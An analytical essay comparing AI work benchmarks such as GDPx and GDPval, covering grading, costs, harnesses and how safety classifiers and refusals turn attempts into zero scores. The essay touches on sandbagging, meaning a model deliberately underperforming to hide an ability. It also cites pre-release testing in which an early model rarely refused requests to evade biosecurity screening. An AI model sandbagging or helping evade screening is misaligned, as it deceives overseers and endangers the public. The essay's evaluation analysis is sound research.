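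The November order conflicted with opinions on Twitter, where Kan and colleagues report that people were criticising 6.2 Astra and praising Neon. They stand by their ranking and argue that online opinion mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, because few of the people posting give models hard enough problems. This explanation is plausible, since they themselves call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. But at launch, they were "pleasantly surprised" that a version of the ranking matched their own impressions of the models. If users' impressions can support the ranking, the disagreement on Twitter should count at least a little against it.

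### Who led in which field

The launch post names the leaders in most of the domains:

| Domains | Best model at launch |
|---|---|
| Quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Biology, software engineering | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| RSI, materials science | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Muse Wonder Full |
| Finance, law | None, with almost every model on exactly 0 |

Astra won RSI by a wide margin, while Carbon led only narrowly in software engineering. Without the two near-empty domains, Opus's average rises to about 14.7%, and some of its results are much higher. The axis on the website's chart of domain scores runs to 40%, so the best scores in single domains are presumably well above the totals.

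In November, 6.2 Astra took first place overall even though SemiAnalysis calls it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a milder form of the same weakness on an outside measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch AI's general capability index, but 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the software version. A software company could therefore be making a mistake by buying the top model on GDPx.

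Google led in biology both times, first with Carbon and then with Neon. SemiAnalysis suspected each time that this was mainly because of what the models from Google's rivals block or refuse. In November, SemiAnalysis judged Google to be well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in nearly all other domains.

### Cost per task and the frontier

The GDPx website charts score against average cost per task. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the distance from $1 to $2 is the same as from $10 to $20. Readers can switch this axis to output tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes, to see how much a model produces regardless of its price.

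Opus's lead at launch was expensive. TecStudio's *Gemini 4 Carbon perde por pouco para Claude em benchmark* (2026) puts its cost at $51 per task, against $16 for Carbon. If we treat the scores as success rates, that is about $425 per success for Opus and $147 for Carbon. Choosing Opus over Carbon adds $35 per task and about 1.1 successes per hundred tasks, so each additional success costs around $3,200. That could still be worth paying for a firm designing chips, provided it can tell the good attempts from the bad ones, but the extra money buys nothing if the 1.1-point lead is due to chance.

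A model is on the chart's Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both score and cost and better on at least one. Buyers who care only about score and cost can ignore the other models. The top scorer is always on the frontier regardless of its cost, so Opus would have been on it even at $500 per task.

Six models were on the launch frontier, with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at the cheap end, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol in the middle, and Carbon and Opus at the top. GPT-6 Astra was not on the frontier, and only Opus and Carbon scored higher, so Astra must have cost at least as much as Carbon. Luna was on the frontier despite scoring below DeepSeek, so it must have cost less than DeepSeek.

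By 26 November, OpenAI's models made up the whole frontier except at its cheapest end, where DeepSeek 4.1 Flash just kept a place. Fable 5.2 was not on the frontier. Only 6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable, so it must have cost the same or less, which fits SemiAnalysis's description of Fable as smart but expensive. Carbon also lost its place, so some OpenAI model must have matched or beaten its 10.9% without costing more.

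Lower prices helped OpenAI. Artificial Analysis reports that a million tokens of input to 6.2 Astra cost $8 and a million tokens of output cost $40, both 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier round, fell by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40. Agents benefit from this more than chatbots do, because the harness typically sends the growing record of the task back to the model in every round. Take an invented attempt with 0.2 million tokens of new input, 5 million of cached input and 0.2 million of output:

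| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Cached input | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| **Total** | **$17.00** | **$11.60** |

The attempt becomes 32% cheaper, although the headline prices fell by only 20%.

Prices per token can also make a model look more expensive than it is to use. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but about the same per coding task at the highest effort, because it used a third as many tokens.

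Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) says Google launched Carbon at half price, with no confirmed end date for the discount. Artificial Analysis uses the full price in its charts. If Carbon's $16 cost on GDPx reflects the discount, its full cost is about $32. Carbon would still have been on the launch frontier at that cost, since only Opus scored higher and it cost $51. But GPT-6 Astra might also have been on the frontier if it cost less than $32.

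The frontier also depends on the benchmark. In mid-November, OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index too, but Anthropic and Meta also had models on it. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on that index, which guarantees it a place on the frontier.

### Harness, effort and limits

Each point on the cost chart represents a model run with particular settings, and the same model can appear at a different point if the testers change them.

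The harness is one of these settings. For its index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, Carbon in Google's Antigravity CLI and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. This shows what customers get if they use each company's own product. Running every model in the same harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, but that harness may suit one model better than the others. Opus beat Carbon by 62 to 59 on the coding index, whereas Carbon narrowly won software engineering on GDPx. The choice of harness could be part of the reason, but the tasks also differ.

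Scores and costs also depend on effort, a setting in many models for how much they reason before they act, with labels such as "high" and "max". More effort usually costs more and often raises the score. Artificial Analysis prints the label next to the model's name, and its comparison of Opus and Carbon is between Opus at max and Carbon at high. It also found several effort levels of GPT-6 Astra on its frontier of score against tokens used. One model can therefore have several scores and costs, but the GDPx ranking has only one entry per model name. Someone who plans to run Opus at low effort shouldn't expect either its 12.0% score or its $51 cost.

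Limits on time, rounds or spending matter most for slow models. If a tester stops every attempt at $30, a model that needs $20 for a typical task loses little, but one that needs $50 fails most tasks because it can't finish them. Opus's average was $51, so at least one attempt must have cost at least that much, or at least $17 if the figure adds up three attempts. Any spending limit on GDPx was therefore fairly generous.

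### How a safety block becomes a zero

Kan and colleagues name cybersecurity, biology and alignment as the domains where safety classifiers sometimes stop a model. The first two are easy to understand, because attackers use the same skills as defenders, and people who want to make a pathogen use the same skills as vaccine researchers. Alignment researchers often try to provoke a model into deceiving or disobeying people, and a classifier could mistake such an experiment for an attack.

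A safety block can happen at any point in an attempt. The harness may then retry or stop. If it stops, the grader receives unfinished work or none, and the attempt usually scores 0. A refusal has the same result. The grade alone doesn't show whether the model was blocked, refused, or tried the task and failed.

Long tasks give a classifier many chances to intervene. A classifier with a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in each round would interrupt 63% of attempts that last 100 rounds. Classifiers that rarely interrupt people asking single questions could therefore be a serious obstacle for an agent.

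Here is the effect on a total. An invented model averages 11% in eight domains and hits a block on every attempt in the other three. Its score is

(8 × 11% + 3 × 0%) / 11 = 8%

The blocks lowered the model's score by three points, if it would also have scored 11% in those three domains. They probably lower its average cost too, because an attempt that stops early uses few tokens. If the model costs $20 per task in the other eight domains and $2 in the blocked three, its average cost, with the domains weighted equally, falls from $20 to about $15. This moves the model down and to the left on the cost chart, so a buyer who never does biology would find that it scores higher and costs more than the chart shows.

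Safety blocks may have decided second place at launch. GPT-6 Astra finished 1.3 points behind Carbon, or 14.3 points summed across the eleven domains. If blocks lowered Astra's score by about five points more than Carbon's in each of the three affected domains, they account for the whole gap.

Testers can choose how to handle a safety block. Artificial Analysis lists one of its results as Fable 5.1 "max with fallback", which presumably means another model takes over when a safety system stops Fable. This would turn some zeros into passes, but the score would then reflect the combined work of two models.

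Developers can also move a restriction from the classifier into the model. Kan and colleagues found that 6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but that the model itself refuses tasks the older classifiers used to block. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, tested versions of 6.2 Astra with different safeguards before its release on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas GPT-6 Astra without classifiers had refused more often. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

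That fits what SemiAnalysis saw, but it doesn't prove that the same change lowered any GDPx score. SecureBio tested requests that a model should refuse, while GDPx tasks are presumably legitimate work. The score is the same whether the classifier or the model stops the attempt, but the difference can matter a lot to customers. A developer can switch off a separate classifier for a laboratory it trusts, but a trained refusal stays in the model until the developer supplies a different version.

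### Meta's lead in cybersecurity

In the launch post, Kan and colleagues call Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity "by a meaningful margin" and use it to illustrate how much safety classifiers matter when choosing a model. Muse Wonder Full came fourth overall with 9.0%, while Muse Wonder scored 6.8%.

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are easily confused. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces them together as the company's most capable models and distinguishes them by how customers get access. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API or through Muse Code, its coding product, while Muse Wonder Full is available to Muse Code subscribers. This difference explains why Full has no public price and is missing from the GDPx cost chart. It also means that a security firm that wants to build Full into its own software would need more than a Muse Code subscription.

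The different routes might also affect the scores. If SemiAnalysis ran Full inside Muse Code and the other model through the API, part of the 2.2-point gap between them could come from the harness. Cybersecurity alone could explain the gap only if Full scored 24 points higher than the other model there.

A model can score high in cybersecurity and still have safeguards. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta trained both models to refuse requests that assist harmful acts, while supporting defensive work such as finding flaws in code. A model that accurately distinguishes the two would do well on legitimate security tasks and still refuse to help attackers. A model with looser safeguards would also do well on those tasks, so distinguishing between the two models would require a separate test with harmful requests.

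### The ranking without three domains

SemiAnalysis responded to the blocks by publishing a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. In the launch version of this ranking, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held the top places. Carbon was the only other model close to Opus and Astra, while Meta, SpaceXAI and the open-weight models (those anyone can download) were well behind. This was the ranking that matched the impressions of Kan and colleagues.

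Dropping the three domains could raise Opus's score from 12.0% to at most 16.5% over the remaining eight. It would reach 16.5% only if it had scored zero in all three.

The November version is harder to interpret, because it also switches law and finance from binary to partial grading. An invented model shows how the two changes mix. It averages 15% in six domains, hits a block on every attempt in the three sensitive ones, and never completes a task in law or finance, though it meets 40% of the criteria in both:

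| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| All eleven domains, binary grading in law and finance | 8.2% |
| Without the three sensitive domains | 11.3% |
| Without them and with partial grading in law and finance | 21.3% |

The score rises by 13 points, but only three of those come from removing the blocked domains. Attributing the whole rise to safety classifiers would overstate their effect about fourfold. The ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to safety, since a model that is never blocked but writes decent legal memos moves up too. A ranking with only the blocked domains removed, as at launch, would show the effect of the blocks separately.

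### Usefulness and ability

Kan and colleagues write that one could argue that either ranking is correct. The main ranking counts a block as a failure because classifiers limit what a model can do for people in biology or security. But the researchers also find it "quite unfair" to lower a model's intelligence score because it refused a task on safety grounds.

The main ranking's treatment of safety blocks is right for most buyers. If the classifier blocks a hospital laboratory's analysis, the laboratory gets no result for its money, even if the model could have done the work. But customers don't all face the same safeguards. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) describes a cybersecurity version of Carbon with fewer guardrails, which Google offers to selected defenders. Those defenders could learn very little about the version they use from a zero scored by the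 public one.

A blocked attempt is nearly worthless as a measure of ability, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give direct evidence of how much it can hide. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network, to test whether models can carry out an attack on their own. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. On GDPx, however, GPT-6 Astra finished behind Muse Wonder Full in cybersecurity. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far, so Muse Wonder Full might be just as capable, but GPT-6 Astra's lower GDPx score is clearly no evidence that it lacks the skill.

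The second ranking doesn't recover this hidden ability, because it leaves out the three sensitive domains, even for models that had no trouble with blocks there, and scores only the other eight. If the goal is to measure general intelligence, this discards a lot of valid data. SecureBio's method is better because it tests the same underlying model with and without safeguards, so any difference in results comes from the safeguards. But an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to do this.

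Testers without such access could at least report how many attempts each model lost to blocks. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts in cybersecurity, a classifier stops 40 of them, and 6 of the other 20 succeed. Its success rate is 10% for users of the public version and 30% among the attempts that weren't blocked. The second figure probably overstates its ability, because the tasks that pass a classifier may well be less risky and easier. Still, reporting both figures is far more informative than reporting only the 10%, which a mediocre model that was never blocked could also score.

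### The word "sandbagged"

Both SemiAnalysis posts describe the leading models' scores as "sandbagged" by safety classifiers. In AI safety, sandbagging normally means that a model deliberately underperforms on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability from its developers. SemiAnalysis uses the word loosely, to mean that something lowered the score.

A classifier can interrupt a model that is performing as well as it can. In a refusal, the model itself openly declines the task. A model that deliberately underperforms hides this by appearing to attempt the task while submitting work with a mistake it could have avoided.

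Classifier blocks, refusals and deliberate underperformance require different checks. The record of an attempt should show where a classifier interrupted it or where the model declined, and switching the classifier off should raise the score if the model has the ability. A model that underperforms on purpose leaves a record that looks like an ordinary failure, and removing the classifier wouldn't raise its score. The low scores that SemiAnalysis attributes to classifiers are therefore not evidence that Opus, Fable or Astra tried to deceive anyone.

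## How GDPx differs from GDPval and other tests of professional work

OpenAI released GDPval on 25 September 2025. Kan and colleagues write that GDPval, including the derivatives others have built from it, is still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of major new models. They think it is out of date and offer GDPx as a successor. The two benchmarks differ in how their makers chose the work, how they grade it and what a score means.

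### How OpenAI chose and made the tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital. Up to 40% of a qualifying occupation's work could therefore be done away from a computer, and GDPval doesn't test that part.

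This procedure gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI then hired people from each occupation to write tasks. Applicants needed at least four years of experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten, and those it hired had 14 years of experience on average.

Each expert built tasks from work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work the expert produced in response. The model receives only the request and the files, and the expert's work is the standard for grading. At least three reviewers checked every task, including one from the same occupation who had to confirm that a colleague could do it with the material provided.

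One public task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is for a sound technician on tour with a band. The request describes five musicians, their microphones, monitors and instruments, and who wants to hear whom. The technician has to draw a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with an icon for every piece of equipment and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The plan is easy to get wrong and a venue would need it to be right, though drawing it takes no knowledge at the frontier of any field.

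The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Half of the public tasks take an expert five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours. Professionals asked by OpenAI to rate the public tasks out of five gave them an average of 4.5 for how representative they were and 3.3 for difficulty.

### Grading by comparison with an expert

GDPval has no answer key. An expert from the relevant occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which a human expert produced. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons with the human expert's work that it wins or ties.

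The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Expert grading is expensive. In 2025, each model did each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

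Experts also disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues count two graders as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, half if only one of them calls a tie, and not at all if they pick opposite winners. On this measure human graders agreed 71% of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better, and that each grader independently recognises it with the same probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

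*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

and *q* is about 82%. A model that really did better work than the expert on every task would then win only 82% of its comparisons. The real limit varies, since graders agreed more often about weak models, but a GDPval score of 100% is hardly attainable.

OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' place. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only five points below the human figure, but the same calculation gives it a 74% chance of recognising the better work, against 82% for a person. The model agreed least with the experts when grading OpenAI's own strong models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI lists 12 of the 220 tasks as ones the model cannot grade. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

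### What the models scored in 2025

The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. OpenAI's models had win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the improvement over time as roughly linear. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours.

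A loss didn't necessarily mean bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing work to new experts, who most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used it but the human's was better. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by these ratings at most about 18% of all its work both lost and was unfit for use. The same model could be described as beating an expert 39% of the time or, assuming its winning work was usable, as producing usable work roughly 80% of the time.

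Those models are now more than a year old, and the current figures come from a different version of the test.

### GDPval-AA ranks models against each other

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's 220 public tasks as GDPval-AA, now in version 2.1. Every model works in the same harness, called Stirrup, with access to a command line and the web. The model has up to 250 turns per task, where a turn is one message and the tool calls in it. When the attempt fills 70% of the model's context window, the harness prompts for a summary and clears the earlier turns. A model can give up if it explains why.

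According to Artificial Analysis, the grader then compares two models' work on the same task, labelled A and B in random order. The judge is one of three AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the task, the reference files and both submissions are all in front of it. Software converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, if two models have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the first should win with probability

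1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. Only differences matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. These were the top models in late November:

| Model | Elo | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
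| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |

Opus should beat Muse Wonder Full in only 51% of comparisons. Even its 36-point lead over Fable 5.2 is just short of the roughly 37 points needed to exceed the two models' combined margins of error, but its lead over Qwen4 Max is large enough.

GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, not with experts. An Elo rating has no upper limit, so the ranking can go on as models improve, and Patwardhan and colleagues had already suggested replacing the human baseline with strong models for this reason. But we can't tell from a rating of 1866 whether Opus's stage plan is better than the sound technician's.

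### Is GDPval out of date?

Kan and colleagues say that agents "weren't really even a thing yet" when OpenAI designed GDPval. They argue that this shaped its tasks and makes it "woefully inadequate" for today's strongest models.

The history is somewhat exaggerated, because OpenAI's models in the 2025 tests could already make a file, look at it and correct it, which makes them agents under any ordinary definition. They had web search and a tool for running code. In one experiment, GPT-5 was told to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five points.

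The complaint about the tasks is much stronger, and the GDPval paper supports it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that each request contains the full context and that the model answers once, without being able to ask questions. They excluded work that depends on proprietary software, talking to other people or unwritten knowledge. The typical public task provides one reference file and requires one file in return. GDPval has no equivalent of SWE-CoWork, the simulated software company described earlier, where the agent has to get the requirements from its colleagues.

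OpenAI tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled to work out the missing context. The original tasks therefore leave out a difficult part of the job, and running them in a better harness, as Artificial Analysis does, doesn't change that.

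GDPval-AA can't confidently rank its top five models. At launch, GDPx couldn't separate first from fifth place either, by the rough test used at the start, but by late November it could. GDPx therefore has the better record of separating the best models, though this is based on one comparison over one month.

The two benchmarks also rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx, but no OpenAI model is among the top fifteen entries on GDPval-AA, even though one of the three judges is OpenAI's. Gemini 4 Carbon scored twice as high as DeepSeek 4.1 Flash on GDPx, but on GDPval-AA the newer October version of Flash is ahead, 1746 to 1733, a gap well within the margin of error.

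Both results can be right, since Carbon and Flash may be about equally good at ordinary office work and far apart on difficult specialist problems, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis would predict. OpenAI's absence may have more to do with presentation. GDPval's human graders often considered structure, style and format as well as correctness, and a judge that picks the better of two documents probably does too. A pass-or-fail check on a chip-design task doesn't score presentation.

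Artificial Analysis has moved towards longer tasks. Its Intelligence Index does not include GDPval-AA, and the index's largest test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, whose projects span several simulated weeks and thousands of source files. A newer test is better than GDPval for finding out which of the strongest models is best at hard, open-ended work. This conclusion is narrower than the one Kan and colleagues draw, because GDPval was also built to compare AI with people.

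### What GDPval has in its favour

The most valuable thing in GDPval is the human work. Because OpenAI recorded how long the experts took, Patwardhan and colleagues could estimate how much time a model saves. Suppose an expert gives the task to a model once, checks the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the chance that the work is good enough and *H* the time an expert needs without help. On the public tasks *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and Patwardhan and colleagues used its win rate, 39%, for *w*. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times as fast.

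With GPT-4o, the same arrangement was slower than working without a model, because the model's work so rarely passed review. With a perfect model as fast as GPT-5, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast as without one, because checking would still take 109 minutes. These estimates don't account for disastrous mistakes that the reviewer misses. They also include time for reviewing the model's work but not the human's, which often needs checking too. Even so, they turn a benchmark score into something an employer could use, and calculating them requires knowing how long people take to do the tasks.

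GDPval's second advantage is its link to the economy, which makes it more suitable than GDPx for questions about jobs. But the link is looser than its name implies, because every occupation has the same number of tasks regardless of its total wages, and the public tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

Finally, 220 of GDPval's tasks are public, along with their files. Artificial Analysis could not have built its own version of the test without them, and anyone who doubts a result can read the task. The disadvantage is that any model trained after September 2025 may have seen the tasks, a problem that grows with time.

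### Why 48% and 12% are not on the same scale

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval in 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, scored 12.0% on GDPx. These scores don't show that Opus got worse, or even that GDPx is four times as hard.

The loan memo's only fault is that it runs three lines onto a second page, and binary grading gives it 0. A GDPval grader would compare it with a credit analyst's memo. The same model memo would win easily if the analyst had overlooked the amendment, but it would lose if the analyst's memo was just as accurate and fit on one page.

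A model's win rate against human experts depends on how good the experts' work is. If experts fully meet the standard on only 12% of a set of hard tasks, a model that produces work of the same quality would score 12% under binary grading but still win about half of its comparisons. On easy tasks, a model might fully meet the standard 90% of the time but lose most comparisons to experts whose work is a little more polished.

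Ties complicate the GDPval figure further. If a model and an expert are equally good and tie in a share *t* of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so the model wins or ties

(1 + *t*) / 2

of the time. With 10% ties, equality is at 55%, and a score of 48% is further below the expert than it looks.

The tasks themselves also differ, since OpenAI took them from people's regular work and SemiAnalysis wanted ones that leading models would mostly fail.

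No formula converts GDPx scores to GDPval scores or back. The only sound way to compare the two benchmarks is to run the same models on both and compare the rankings, as with Carbon and DeepSeek.

### Agents' Last Exam

In November, Kan and colleagues named *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) as a second benchmark whose fields they think were chosen wrongly. The University of California, Berkeley, led the project, with more than 250 experts from industry. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 of the tasks were still waiting for a final quality check when the paper came out in June.

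Sun and colleagues used O*NET and the US government's classification of occupations to avoid leaving out any field. They grouped occupations that use software in similar ways, excluded those whose main work isn't digital, and arrived at 55 fields in 13 larger domains. GDPval ranks industries by economic size, which Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided. They included agriculture and education regardless of their economic size, and a large industry doesn't automatically get more tasks.

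By Sun and colleagues' count, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields, and sixteen earlier benchmarks together miss 13. They used a language model to help sort the other benchmarks' subjects into their own list of fields, and a benchmark will always look complete when measured against a list made for it. The count is still a useful reminder that GDPval's 44 occupations are a small part of professional work.

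The experts submitted projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. Each project had to be a whole piece of work that a program could check. For example, Sun and colleagues would accept a request to rebuild an existing game, since a program can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the results. They would reject "design a game with monsters", because nobody can say objectively whether the result is right.

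GDPx differs from GDPval mainly in that code does nearly all of the grading. Sun and colleagues send a task back if the only way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. In the minority of cases that need a judge, such as video clips, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

The most common rule combines binary and partial grading. For example, a task might ask for the instructions that guide a cutting machine. The grader first checks whether the tool collides with anything. If it does, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the design. The rule suggested earlier for the loan task also combines binary and partial grading.

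Grading by code is cheap and repeatable, and it avoids GDPval's disagreements between experts. But it limits which tasks a benchmark can include. A persuasive sales pitch or sensible advice has no reference file to compare with, so a benchmark that requires checkable results will underrepresent such work, however many fields it covers.

Sun and colleagues tested agents on the public tasks, which they divide into three tiers. Near-Term tasks are ones that current agents can partly do. Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and Last-Exam has the hardest. The figures are the shares of tasks with full marks:

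| Model and harness | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% | 20.0% | 2.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

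ALE-Claw is the researchers' own simple harness. These are results from June, and several generations of models have come out since.

The 2.6% in the hardest tier is a single task out of 38. Sun and colleagues describe that tier as the workflows on which most agents get nothing, so the near-zero scores partly follow from how the tier is defined, as with GDPx. Partial scores are more informative, since GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 11.2% on those tasks without fully completing any.

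Opus 4.7 did much better in Cursor than in Claude Code, which is made by the same company as Opus. But across well-built systems, the model explained about three times as much of the variation as the harness did.

On the Berkeley tasks, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged roughly 50–55% in business and law, among their better fields, and under 25% in education. On GDPx, newer models scored almost exactly 0 in finance and law. The Berkeley scores include partial grades, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the Berkeley scores make it very unlikely that models simply can't do legal or financial work. GDPx's near-zero scores must be due in large part to the difficulty of its particular tasks and to binary grading.

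Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and comparatively few from carrying out a good plan badly. Agents without knowledge of how a profession works tended to write a quick script when a specialist would have used the proper software. This supports SemiAnalysis's decision to go to specialist companies.

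### Freelance jobs and simulated offices

According to Sun and colleagues, the Remote Labor Index has about 250 projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs take hours or days, and human experts grade the results. Upwork is an appealing source because each project is work that someone wanted done and could describe to a stranger. But companies rarely give their most sensitive or complicated work to a freelancer they have never met, so the index is probably a poor measure of skill in chip design or merger law. By Sun and colleagues' count, it covers 14 of the 55 fields, slightly fewer than GDPval.

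Mercor's APEX-Agents, a test of banking, law and consulting work, is closer to GDPx in subject. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 33 simulated workplaces, each with about 166 files, and 480 tasks set in them. Experts estimated that a task would take a person 1.8 hours on average. Most tasks require only a message in reply, and 58 require a file. One of the shorter tasks is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The main difficulty is finding the right information among the files.

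The task writers tested their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revised them based on the results. By late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on Mercor's leaderboard, which now uses version 1.1 of the benchmark. Tasks written to challenge one generation of models can become fairly easy within a year, and the same could happen to GDPx.

Differences in rubric length alone can produce gaps as large as the one between a score of 75% in banking, law and consulting on APEX-Agents and zeros in finance and law on GDPx. APEX-Agents has about four criteria per task, while the legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey has between 44 and 90, with a median of 55. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of twenty criteria, an agent that meets each criterion 93% of the time would pass 75% of tasks with four criteria but only 2% of tasks with 55. Readers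 therefore need to know how many criteria an attempt had to meet before they take a low score on a legal benchmark as a sign of poor legal ability.

The table sets the six tests side by side:

| Benchmark | How it chooses work | How it grades | The standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Eleven fields where SemiAnalysis expects the best models to matter most | Binary by default in finance and law | The requirements of each task, which the makers want to be hard for the best models |
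| GDPval | High-wage digital occupations in the nine largest US sectors | Experts compare unlabelled pieces of work | An experienced professional's work on the same task |
| GDPval-AA | GDPval's 220 public tasks | AI judges compare two models' work | The other models, with one fixed at 1600 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 digital fields based on O*NET, with projects that experts had finished | Mostly code, often with a condition that an attempt must meet to score at all | Reference files and rubrics from the experts |
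| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects from Upwork | Human experts | The experts' judgement of a finished project |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks in simulated workplaces | Rubrics with about four criteria per task | The criteria for each task |

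## What outsiders can check and who has an interest in the results

SemiAnalysis reports on GDPx in a newsletter and on a website. Both newsletter posts are labelled "Paid", so only subscribers can read them in full. The website, by Kan and colleagues, is open to everyone and has a leaderboard, a page for each domain and a page of attempts called "Rollouts".

### What the website lets a reader check

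The leaderboard mostly lets readers check arithmetic and consistency. The cost chart can show one domain at a time, so a reader can average a model's eleven domain scores and compare the result with the published total. If the two match for several models, the domains are almost certainly weighted equally.

The leaderboard is live, so old copies are worth keeping. Gemini 4 Carbon's score stayed the same through November, as it should if nobody changed the tasks, the graders or its attempts.

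A reader needs the full record of an attempt to check whether its grade was right. An expert who also had the task's files and grader could regrade the work.

Each of 20 models makes three attempts at each of 206 tasks, for a total of 12,360 attempts. If an expert regrades 50 of them at random and agrees with every grade, the rate of wrong grades is very likely below 6%. The expert couldn't draw that conclusion from 50 attempts that SemiAnalysis picked as illustrations. Because a random 50 would contain only a few passes, the expert should also check a separate sample of passes.

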